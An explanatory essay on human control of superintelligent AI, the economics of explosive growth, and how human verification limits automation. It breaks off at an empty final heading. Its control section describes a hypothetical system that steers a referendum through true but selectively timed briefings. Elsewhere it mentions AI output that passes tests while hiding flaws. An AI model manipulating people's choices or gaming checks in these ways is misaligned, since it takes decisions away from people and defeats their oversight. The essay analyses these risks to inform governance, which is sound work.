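# Human control of superintelligent systems, economic growth and individual choice

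## What does it mean for people to control a superintelligent system?

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. None exists, but researchers, company heads and legislators argue about whether people could control one. The debate usually also includes the hopes that such a system would make economies grow very fast and that individuals' choices would still be respected. Whether human control, rapid growth and respect for individual choices are compatible depends a good deal on what each term means, and "control" is the hardest to define.

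Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine cheap, generally intelligent machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early versions quickly build better ones, and growth rates rise, "plausibly by several orders of magnitude". World output now grows at about 3% a year, so an increase of two orders of magnitude would mean 300% growth, with the economy quadrupling annually. This is far above the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, about 30% a year. No such growth has been observed, and the three authors say they assume the scenario to explore its consequences.

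Control also differs from alignment, which is the degree to which a system's aims match the intentions of its controllers, meaning whoever holds final authority over it. A good doctor may treat an unconscious patient exactly as the patient would wish, but the patient has no control over what the doctor does.

### Four strengths of control

Suppose a region's government asks a superintelligent system to double the region's energy supply. How much do people still decide?

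If officials must approve each step a superintelligent system takes, they formally decide nearly everything. The system proposes a survey of the coast, then a reactor design, a land purchase and a route for a power line, and nothing happens until someone signs. This gives officials control over means, so they can choose wind at one site and nuclear at the next. But their approval gives them control only to the extent that they understand what they are signing. If the system produces thousands of design changes a day, officials must either approve them without proper review or slow the whole project to the pace at which they can read.

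Control over ends requires less of people. The government sets the target and the limits (double the electricity supply by 2040, keep bills where they are, leave the river alone) and can revise them later, while the system chooses the steps. If voters regret the flooding of a valley in year three, they can lower the target and perhaps get some of the valley back. They do not choose between nuclear and wind unless someone wrote that choice into the goal. This kind of control therefore depends heavily on how the goal is drafted and on verification, which means checking that the result is what people wanted, including where no simple measure shows it. For example, a system could double the region's annual output but deliver most of it in July, leaving too little for the rest of the year.

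People who have only a veto or an off switch can stop a system but can't direct it to do something else. That power is useful if they notice a problem in time and can tolerate the consequences of stopping. Once the region has dismantled its old plants, switching off the system that balances the grid may cause a blackout, in which case nobody would dare to use the switch even though it still works. An off switch also requires corrigibility, a system's disposition to let its controllers correct it, change it or turn it off.

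Constitutional limits are rules that people fix in advance, such as that the system may not take a home without the owner's consent, exceed the budget or interfere with a neighbouring region's grid. The limits are supposed to hold even when no one is watching. They can also bind the government, so that a later minister cannot order the system to seize the homes. Their drawback is rigidity, because the region is stuck with anything the drafters forgot. Making the rules easy to amend would reduce this problem, but they would then offer little protection.

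A "stronger" arrangement in this sense leaves more decisions to people, but it doesn't necessarily work better. A region with a few effective limits may have more control over its future than one whose officials approve thousands of decisions they don't understand. Governments could also combine the four arrangements, for example by approving each reactor but leaving the wiring to the system.

### What people choose, and what they would choose

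Respect for individual choices raises a similar difficulty, because a person's preferences can mean what she chooses now, what she would choose if informed, or what she would endorse after reflection. For example, a resident may now object to a power line over the hill behind her house. If she learned that the alternative was a buried cable that would add a fifth to her bill, she might accept the line. After some months of thinking and arguing with her neighbours, she might change her mind again and decide that the hill matters more to her than the money.

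Following her present choice may leave her worse off by her own standards, but a system that follows her informed choice could build the line over her protest and report that she agrees. She would have trouble proving otherwise, since the evidence is a prediction of what she would choose if she were informed. Her reflective view is even harder to determine because it may depend on which arguments she hears first. Each step away from what she says now, even if well meant, shifts authority from her to whoever makes the prediction. This seems a good reason to give present choices special weight when judging who is in control, even where her informed choice or reflective view is a better guide to her welfare.

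### Choosing without being in control

Relying on people's present choices also has a weakness, because a clever enough system could produce those choices. *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, a forum essay whose author admits to being confused about the matter, describes a system that understands and predicts people better than they do themselves, and knows enough psychology to bring about whatever outcome its goals favour. On this account, the system would have settled every choice before anyone made it, and it would be false to say that people were in charge. The designers might give the system the goal of preserving the experience of free will, in which case people would go on deliberating and voting while the system still determined the results.

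In the energy case, suppose there is a referendum on whether to build reactors or wind farms. The system writes the briefing papers and picks the date. It chooses January because cold weather that month moves, say, four voters in a hundred towards nuclear power. Every sentence in the papers is true, nobody interferes with the ballots, and reactors win narrowly. If the system's goals had favoured wind, it would have chosen June, and wind would have won.

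People lose control over a choice when a system can predict what they will choose, prefers a particular result, and has the means to act on that preference. Prediction alone does not take control away, just as a waiter who knows what a regular will order has not ordered for him. As a rough test, voters have some control if the outcome would have been different had they cared about different things. They do not have control if only a change in the system's goals would have changed the outcome, even though they are still making choices.

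Several replies to the essay dispute the claim that a system that could steer people would do so. One describes a genie that listens to a wish without manipulating the person making it, then carries it out in the spirit of the request. The genie would grant even a ruinous wish, perhaps after showing a pop-up box to confirm it, which is about the smallest possible step from a present choice towards an informed one. Another reply is about how much slack a system's preferences contain. A system with no slack would arrange the exact second at which somebody sips a glass of water if that second were even marginally better, while one with enough slack could foresee the sip and leave it alone.

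The essay finds this unsatisfactory. If a system can get people to ask for anything at all without coercing them, then leaving them in control seems to require that nothing influence their minds. But a useful system cannot avoid influencing people, because somebody or something has to decide which facts come first in the briefing papers, and no order is neutral.

The genie reply looks logically right, because a system could have the power to steer people and not use it. But it doesn't explain how anyone would build such a system or distinguish it from a subtle manipulator. The essay's premise is also a supposition. One reply doubts that any finite intelligence could predict and coordinate a society so completely, given chaotic effects. Researchers do run experiments on AI persuasion, but shifting opinions in a conversation is far less than determining every choice in a region.

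### How the three conditions could clash

If the essay's argument had succeeded, it would have shown that human authority is logically incompatible with the existence of a superintelligent system, whatever anyone paid or agreed to. A simpler example of such a conflict arises if every resident has an absolute veto over anything within sight of her house, and the government has the authority to get the supply doubled regardless. In some layouts, both powers cannot hold. The only solution is to weaken one of them, for example by giving residents compensation instead of a veto.

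In a clash through economic cost, the region can meet all three conditions together, but its economy grows more slowly. If officials need a week to check each design, the power arrives later. Delay can affect people's survival as well as their comfort. Bostrom and colleagues think technology to free human lifespans from ageing might plausibly follow soon after superintelligence, so the speed of the transition could decide whether people who are already old live to benefit. They also think the risk of AI-caused destruction would not be very small, which is a reason to spend the week checking. Cheaper and faster checking would ease this kind of clash.

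It would not necessarily ease a clash that arises from competition or politics. A region might be willing to pay for careful checks but drop them because a neighboring region skips them and attracts its factories. Bostrom and colleagues expect that a race among AI developers would reduce investment in safety research, willingness to accept delays for installing and testing control methods, and use of any method that needs a lot of computing power or hampers performance. In the political case, whoever holds the controls uses them against everyone else. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist quoted in Common Dreams, attributes the risk entirely to the people behind the software and sees no prospect of superintelligence.

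### The main positions

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants superintelligence to be designed for human control from the start. Suleyman (2025), in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, says that it must remain "unequivocally subordinate to humanity" forever, and he lists abundant clean energy among the benefits. A companion essay, Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, rejects talk of a race and promises a practical technology that exists only to serve people. It is less clear what "subordinate" means, because Suleyman rules out an unbounded system with total autonomy, but this would still allow anything from a person signing every permit to people setting a short list of limits. He also wants systems to specialise in particular domains such as medicine. A system that outperforms every doctor and does nothing else is not a superintelligence in the general sense,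 so part of his proposal is to avoid building the kind of system that would be hardest to control. He concedes that nobody yet has reassuring answers about how to contain or align superintelligent systems.

TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* describes a post of 22 November 2026 in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, found it hard to imagine people keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraint, or over a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are in every field. He also rejected a "handover" of society to AI and called for technology that gives everyone more agency. These views are consistent only if developers don't build the unconstrained version, or if people can keep their agency without much control over AI. Wang wrote that the industry would probably have to leave its "default path", but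 The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he did not say whether Meta is on it. Meta had already appealed to individual agency in 2025. Tom's Guide's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI superintelligence is 'now in sight'* describes an essay from that year in which the company's chief executive contrasted personal empowerment with a future where central systems do all valuable work and people live on "a dole of its output".

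Some people would accept handing control to a superintelligent system. One commenter on the forum essay asks what the point of controlling a system that already shares our values would be. Another would rather leave the big decisions to such a system than to biased or corrupt officials, and adds that someone else will be deciding either way. This argument has some merit, since a resident with one vote in two million has little authority over the energy supply to hand over. But it assumes that alignment has succeeded, and if alignment had failed, a handover would remove the means of correcting the mistake. In a variant of this proposal, another artificial system would control the first.

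Others oppose building such systems. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI work until federal safety rules exist, and set up a cabinet-level agency. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who complained that Wang had offered no concrete alternative, wants the training of new frontier models to stop immediately and negotiations with China to make the halt international. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, says the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Amodei mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it.

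### How near the question is

Much depends on how far AI has begun to speed up AI research, because a system that could design its own successor unaided might improve very quickly. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reservations, which are that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up is much less certain. Outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence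 METR's evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). People still run the research, mainly with AI as an assistant. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the work but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). On 10 November the company declared that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that it based this on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had said of AI that builds its own successors, "We are not there yet". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research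 right now*, uses a simple model to argue that a doubling of overall progress implies researchers working perhaps ten times faster, and that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, without access to the redacted evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that even among people who fear such an outcome, most think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

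## How fast could an economy with superintelligent systems grow?

Even if AI systems take over AI research, the rest of the economy might not grow much faster. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since around 1880. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived without changing that rate. Economists who have modelled the effect of advanced AI predict anything from growth slightly above 2% to explosive growth, mostly because they disagree about how much the tasks that machines can't do would hold back the rest of the economy.

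### Machines that build more machines

A growing economy can use part of its output to make more equipment, but not more workers. Each extra piece of equipment then adds less output than the last, because a person with two laptops does not do twice the work. If AI systems and robots could replace workers, the economy could produce more workers as well as more equipment. An economy with 10% more output could add 10% more machine workers and 10% more equipment for them to use, then repeat this from a larger base.

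Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculate how cheap a machine worker would have to be for an economy to grow 30% a year, even if technology never improved. They estimate a cost of about $15,000 per worker, based on 2023 hardware prices and a rough figure for how much computation a human brain performs. At that price, an economy that saved about 20% of its output would grow faster than 30% a year, and many Western countries have saved that much. But if matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, which is within the range they consider, then by their formula the economy would have to save everything it produced. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies. However, hardware prices have been halving roughly every two and a half years, so a cost that is too high now might not be in 2040.

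New ideas make the effect stronger. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model with full automation, the production function is

Y = A × K^β

where Y is output, A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, including those that replace workers. The exponent β describes how output responds when machines multiply and technology stays the same. If β is 1, doubling the machines doubles output, as one would expect from building a second copy of every factory, staff included. Technology itself improves according to

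(dA/dt)/A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

The left side is the proportional rate of improvement, and I is the resources that go into research. The exponent λ allows for researchers getting in one another's way, and φ for ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances.

Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β > 1. Suppose the economy doubles both its machines and its research spending. With β = 1, the extra machines double output. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 for λ/φ from US data, so the extra research eventually multiplies technology by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Output therefore rises 2.5 times, and the next doubling of inputs takes less time. With β = 0.6, output would rise only about 1.9 times, and each further doubling of inputs would take longer than the last. The break-even value of β is 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu think β for labour and capital together is well above that today, but nobody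 has measured β in an economy run by machines, and any input that investment can't multiply would lower it.

On this account, growth stopped accelerating about a century ago because people no longer had more children as they got richer, so higher output no longer led to more workers and inventors. Machines that can be copied would restore that link.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, focus on research and argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They estimate that fitting a century of progress into a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, far more than tenfold because of the two kinds of diminishing returns in the equation above. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year once it has matched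 the human total, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, so they could be wrong by a large factor and a century of progress would still fit into the decade. They accept that experiments and laboratory equipment would slow progress, but don't think they would slow it enough to prevent this.

A compressed century would not quite be explosive growth. At 2% a year, income per person rises about sevenfold in a hundred years, and the same rise in ten years would take growth of about 22% a year.

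### Weak links

These arguments are at their strongest when machines can do practically everything. Suppose instead that they can do 90% of tasks, and that the economy needs the other 10% just as much. A simple production function for this case is

Y = 1/(a/K + b/H)

with a = 0.9 for the machine tasks and b = 0.1 for the human ones. K is now the input to each machine task and H the input to each human task. If both start at 1, output is also 1. Raising K to 10 gives an output of 5.3, and raising it to 100 gives 9.2. With unlimited K the first term in the denominator disappears, which leaves H/b, or 10. The human tasks are weak links, and they cap the gain at tenfold however many machines there are.

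They also slow growth long before output reaches the cap. If K grows by 30% every year, output grows by 26% in the first year, about 12% in the tenth and less than 2% in the nineteenth.

Output can pass 10 only if human input (H) grows or machines take over more of the human tasks. Doubling H raises the cap to 20, and so does automating half of the remaining human tasks, which lowers b to 0.05. If the people who used to do those tasks move to the ones that are left, H doubles as well and the cap is 40. Erdil and Besiroglu get a hundredfold gain from automating the same 90%, rather than a tenfold one, because they let every input that automation frees move to the remaining tenth of tasks, which raises H from 1 to 10. Holding H at 1 forever is too strict, but their assumption is probably too generous, because a programmer who loses their job to automation may not make a good nurse.

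The formula also assumes a particular answer to how well an economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, no amount of one task makes up for a lack of another, and at 1 or above no single task is essential. The formula above has σ = 1/2. The results for other values, still with unlimited machine input on 90% of tasks, differ enormously:

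| σ | Output if human input per task stays at 1 | Output if freed inputs move to the human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States, and think it would have to be below about 1/3 to prevent very large gains. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3, just below that threshold, but their figure is for substitution between tasks. When wages rise, firms hand more tasks to machines, which can make capital and labour look like good substitutes even if the tasks are not. So 0.3 could be right for tasks without contradicting the higher estimates, but no one has settled the value for an economy with superintelligent systems.

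### What the weak-link models predict

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the case for caution in a 2019 chapter. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, bottlenecks may hold growth down despite extensive automation, although growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. This is closer to Erdil and Besiroglu's position than it appears in public debate, since nearly everyone's model predicts explosive growth once the last bottleneck is removed.

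Jones and Tonetti try to estimate how long that would take. They begin with two static examples. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so making it unlimited would raise output by about 2% if σ is 1/2, and by less if σ is 0.3. In the second example, cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy and AI does all of it with infinite productivity, which raises output by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3. This assumes that everybody else's work stays the same. If the freed inputs could all move to the remaining tasks, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, the one-off gain would be nearly 80%.

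Superintelligence would remove all cognitive weak links at once. The example suggests that this alone would not produce decades of explosive growth. A superintelligent system would also have to design machines that could do the physical work, and somebody would have to build them.

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation yields ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. They summarise the strength of this feedback in a single number, Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. For their calibrations it is roughly

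Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43x)/3%

where x is the yearly rate at which the share of tasks done by people shrinks, 0.5% is the rate at which people themselves improve and 3% is initial growth in output. If x stays near the rate for American business as a whole, 1.7%, Φ is just below 1. Growth then creeps up to about 2.5% a year by 2075. If x is 4%, as in the computer industry, Φ is about 2. In the version of March 2026, growth in this fast case approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income can't happen, of course. It means that the model has left out whatever would eventually stop the process. By May, Jones was showing a figure of 13% for 2040, so the fast case is sensitive to revisions.

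The historical half of the work is only somewhat better grounded. Jones and Tonetti find that 87% of US business productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was that year. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

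Other recent estimates are just as far apart. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Aghion and Simon Bunel get 0.7 points after changing some of his assumptions. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees with Jones that large changes will take decades. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard Jones speak, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones expects. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks, which seems right.

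Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". This is a judgement, and they warn against placing much confidence in it. It rests partly on how long the transition would take. A 10,000-fold rise in output is only about 12% growth a year if spread over 80 years, but 30% a year over 35 years, and they think 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible transition. They also expect the last tasks to matter most. In the worked example, going from 90% to 95% automation at least doubles the cap, so steady automation could produce decades of modest growth and then a sudden rise. If that is correct, slow growth in the early years is poor evidence against an explosion later. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's slow case, the paths with and without permanent human tasks look the same for 75 years.

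Governments could also restrict automation. Erdil and Besiroglu think this unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country would gain so much by allowing automation while others restricted it. They cite England's attempt, beginning in the 1780s, to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country. Smugglers undermined the restrictions, and Parliament abandoned them in the 1840s. Requiring people to check the machines' work would also limit automation, because human work would remain a bottleneck.

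### Limits without any people in the way

Even if machines could do every task and nobody had to approve anything, the economy would still need energy, land and materials. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that there is a lot of room to grow. The sunlight reaching the Earth exceeds human energy use by about three orders of magnitude, and cities and other built-up areas cover only one or two per cent of habitable land. If each unit of output still needed as much energy and land as it does now, growth of 30% a year would use up a hundredfold margin in about 18 years and a thousandfold margin in about 26.

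These limits would therefore end explosive growth but not prevent it from starting. They are also generous, since reaching them would mean building on nearly all habitable land and capturing nearly all the sunlight, leaving no farms or forests. If people had any say, they would presumably stop well short of that. More efficient production and resources from space would raise the limits, but an economy growing 30% a year would use up even a tenfold increase in about nine years.

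Construction time could limit growth sooner. A superintelligent system might design a reactor in an afternoon, but building the reactor takes steel, and so does building a larger steel mill. The best precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year while catching up with richer countries and reached about 15% at its fastest. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at twice China's best rate. Erdil and Besiroglu don't consider this far-fetched if AI helps with construction, and in their model, delays of a few years between investment and production lower growth only slightly. But China was largely installing technology that already existed elsewhere, while an economy at the technological frontier would have to invent new technology before installing it.

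Some inventions depend on experiments that more thinking cannot speed up. A trial of a drug against ageing must wait for people to age, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result. Simulations would help more in some fields than others. Jones gives the self-driving car as an example of a slow transition. It is still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 race for driverless vehicles in the American desert.

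Erdil and Besiroglu also make a rough estimate from history. Growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since the first farming societies, and one new bottleneck, population, has appeared in that time. Applied to this record, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth accelerates tenfold again. One past case is weak evidence either way. After looking at land, energy and capital, they settle on a considerably lower figure.

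### What the data show so far

National statistics show no explosion in growth. US income per person has stayed on a trend of 2% growth a year while computing has improved enormously, and this trend is the longest and clearest measurement in the debate. According to Jones, an ordinary desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s. Yet information technology earns only a few per cent of US income, because its price fell so fast. Individual occupations show a similar pattern. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and the other parts became more valuable.

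We can't learn much from this evidence about AI systems from the last two or three years, because an extra percentage point of growth for two years would barely be visible in a series that covers a century and a half. The evidence is more useful for assessing Jones and Tonetti's fast case, which starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the historical rate. The economy would have to depart from its historical trend to follow that path. The measured speed-up in AI development at Anthropic isn't a counterexample, because it concerns benchmark scores, not goods or services that anyone bought.

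Statisticians might be missing some of the gains, for instance because free online services have no price. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free content would have added about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged about 2.5%. An error of that size couldn't hide explosive growth, though AI may provide more for free than the early internet did.

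### What growth figures leave out

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, adds up final goods and services at the prices buyers pay. Jones raises the possibility that AI research could give the average person several more decades of healthy life. GDP would then include the price of the treatments but not the value of the extra years. A cheap cure might even lower GDP by replacing years of expensive care.

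Output can also grow without people getting much of it. In the models above, the economy grows fastest when it reinvests heavily, and a new chip factory counts as output whether its chips end up serving people or running machines that build more chip factories. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if consumption by AI systems doesn't count, explosive growth has to come from each person consuming far more, which may be harder than multiplying machines. Average consumption could also rise 30% with the entire gain going to the people who own the machines.

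The figures also don't measure whether anyone wanted the result, except through what people were able to pay. In the region that set out to double its energy supply, they include the power line over the hill as investment but leave out the resident's objection to it. If a system had steered voters into choosing reactors, the reactors would add as much to measured output as if the voters had decided for themselves.

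## Does human supervision slow growth?

If people have to check what superintelligent systems produce, checking becomes one of the weak links that limit growth. How much it slows growth depends on how long each check takes and how much of the output people check. Approving every step would use up all available human hours within about a decade of explosive growth. Setting goals and inspecting results could take far less time, provided the systems are reliable.

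### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose we measure output by how long people would have needed to produce it. If checking an hour's worth of output takes r hours, and people check a share s of the total, each hour of checking supports at most

1/(r × s)

hours' worth of output. With six-minute checks (r = 0.1) on everything (s = 1), the cap is 10. If people check only one item in a hundred, it is 1,000.

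If everyone now employed became a full-time checker, the economy could grow tenfold before reaching the first cap, which would take about nine years at 30% a year. Reaching the second would take 26 years. Once a cap was reached, output could rise only with more checkers or faster checks. To sustain 30% growth and still check everything, the same number of checkers would have to cut the time per check from six minutes to 26 seconds over the following ten years, and to under two seconds over twenty.

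Checking only a sample takes much less time, but more errors get through. Suppose 2% of items are faulty, and a checker examines ten items an hour and spots nine in ten of the faults in them. If she examines every item, one fault goes undetected every 50 hours. If she examines one item in a hundred, output is a hundred times higher, but nearly 20 faults go undetected every hour, about a thousand times as many.

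Checks also cause delay, even when there are plenty of people to do them. A week's review adds 0.4% to the time needed to build a five-year reactor, but it makes an hour of software design take a week. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated systems that look for improvements by testing one idea after another. A more intelligent system picks better ideas, but each test takes just as long. On digital tasks, a superintelligent system finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps needed slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast.

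For example, if a job takes the ordinary system 86 days and the superintelligent one 10, and both must also wait 32 days for permission, the totals are 118 and 42 days. The superintelligent system goes from being 8.6 times as fast to about 2.8 times as fast. Luuk counts this as a safety benefit, though anyone hoping for fast growth would see it as a drawback. The figures depend on the delays he chose for the simulation, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it. Delay also matters less when projects can run side by side, since a hundred reactors can wait for their permits at the same time.

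### Two costs and four kinds of work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around the difference between what machines can do and what people can check. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) In the model, each task has two costs. The first is the cost to automate it:

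c_A = i/K

Here i is how hard the task is for machines, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. As K grows, this cost falls towards zero for every task. The second is the cost to verify the result:

c_H = w × t/S

The checker's wage is w, t is the time before the outcome shows whether the work was good, and S is the checker's experience. A program that won't run fails within milliseconds, while a reactor casing might take 30 years to crack. S lowers the cost of checking because an experienced engineer can foresee some cracks. More computing power does not directly lower that cost.

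Experience may not make checking cheaper, because experienced checkers charge more. If a checker with twice the experience takes half as long but earns three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues think this could happen in the most advanced fields.

A firm automates a task when the cost of automating it (c_A) is below the wage, and it can afford to check the result when the cost of human checking (c_H) is below its checking budget. These two conditions divide all tasks into four zones. Suppose, for example, that machines are cheaper than people for half of all tasks, that firms can afford to check 60% of tasks, and that the two properties are independent.

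| Zone | Cheaper to automate? | Affordable to check? | Share of tasks at first | Share once machines are cheaper at everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 30% | 60% |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 20% | 40% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 30% | 0% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 20% | 0% |

Catalini and colleagues call the verifiable share the "safe industrial zone". Their "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that machines do more cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In this example, it rises from −10 to +40 percentage points. The gap is a rough gauge, as they acknowledge, because it can be negative even when firms can already automate a fifth of all tasks without an affordable way to check them.

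They treat unchecked work as a possible drain on the economy, of size

(1 − τ) × (1 − v) × L

where L is the amount of machine labour, v is the verifiable share of the work that machines do, and τ is alignment, from 0 to 1. With alignment of 0.9 and a verifiable share of 60%, about 4% of machine labour goes into output that looks right but isn't what anybody wanted, such as code that passes its tests and contains a security hole. With perfect alignment nothing is lost, however little people check.

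But the model also assumes that alignment decays when the gap is positive, unless people spend time correcting the systems. Alignment settles at T/(T + ηg), where T is the share of human time spent steering and checking, g is the gap and η is how readily systems drift. If g is 0.4 and η is 0.5, alignment settles at about 0.33 when people spend a tenth of their time on this work and 0.71 when they spend half. So in the model, a society that supervised less would need more supervision later. The curves that Catalini and colleagues plot are illustrations and are not based on estimates.

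They conclude that the capacity to check puts a strict cap on the value people get from machines. Their equations imply something weaker. Effective labour in the model is

H^(1−α) × M^α

where H is human steering and checking, and M is measurable work, including the machine labour that people can verify. This form has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so output has no ceiling even if H never grows. With α at 1/2, a hundredfold increase in M still raises effective labour tenfold, and growth of 30% a year in M raises it by 14% a year. Checking slows growth considerably in this model but does not stop it.

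Supervision sets a ceiling only when checkers run out of hours, as in the 1/(r × s) formula. Catalini and colleagues discuss that limit in words and expect firms to check only a sample of tasks, but their verifiable share depends on the cost of checking a single task, not on how many tasks are waiting.

### Why a firm would skip the check

Work in the runaway risk zone would do no harm if people did it. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate it anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear much of the damage.

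Suppose a firm saves $50 on each job by using AI, a check costs $30, and one unchecked job in a hundred causes $10,000 of damage. Checking prevents nine-tenths of that damage. When everyone's costs are counted, a checked job produces an average gain of $10 and an unchecked job an average loss of $50. But if the firm pays for only a tenth of the damage, it makes an average of $19 on a checked job and $40 on an unchecked one. Checking is more profitable for the firm only if it pays for more than a third of the damage.

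Firms would therefore check more if laws made them pay for more of the damage or required them to buy insurance. Catalini and colleagues expect expert checkers to gather in fields such as medicine, finance and defence, where failures are already expensive for the people responsible. They expect the least checking where harm is spread thinly or arrives late. A firm might also hesitate to pay for better checking methods that its competitors could copy.

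If firms skip the checks, supervision won't slow measured growth. Output figures will rise, and the losses will appear later or fall on somebody else. Catalini and colleagues call the extreme case a "Hollow Economy", with much recorded activity but little that people value. They cite the property company Zillow as a small precedent. Its pricing algorithm overvalued houses until its home-buying business collapsed in 2021.

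### Where checkers come from

People learn to check work largely by doing it. A junior engineer who has spent three years on routine calculations knows which results look wrong. If machines take over the routine calculations, fewer people acquire that knowledge, a problem that Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". In their simplest version, experience changes each year by

practice − d × S

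where d is the fraction that people lose through retirement or forgetting. If d is 10% and automation removes 80% of practice, experience eventually falls by 80% and each check costs five times as much, assuming wages stay the same. Half of that fall happens within seven years.

The evidence so far is mostly about jobs rather than skill. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others (2025) that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaces work, while employment held steady or grew where it mostly assists. This is consistent with a shrinking supply of people who will be able to check AI's work, but nobody has yet shown that young professionals have become worse at spotting errors.

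Existing experts may also be helping to replace themselves. When a lawyer corrects a machine-drafted contract, her correction becomes training data, and the next system requires less of her help. If she refused, another lawyer would probably take the fee. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". It reduces her income but needn't weaken supervision, because people have less to check if the system has really learned to avoid the mistake.

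The assumption that verification will always depend on slow human biology is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues reclassify any check that a machine can perform, such as a software test, as ordinary execution, so only checks that need a person still count as verification. How much verification will remain is an open question, and their own examples suggest that it could shrink a lot. For instance, a computer can check every line of a formal mathematical proof, so a mathematician only has to confirm that the theorem is the one she wanted. Better monitoring tools could show an engineer the three readings that matter out of ten thousand.

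Simulated practice could replace some of the lost training, much as pilots rehearse engine failures they may never meet. But Catalini and colleagues point out that if people can simulate a task perfectly, machines can learn it, so simulators will be least realistic for the work that still needs human judgement. Firms could also use AI to check AI, though both might make the same mistakes. The limit on human hours seems firm, but the cap on output also depends on how many minutes each check takes, which seems open to change.

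### What one company did

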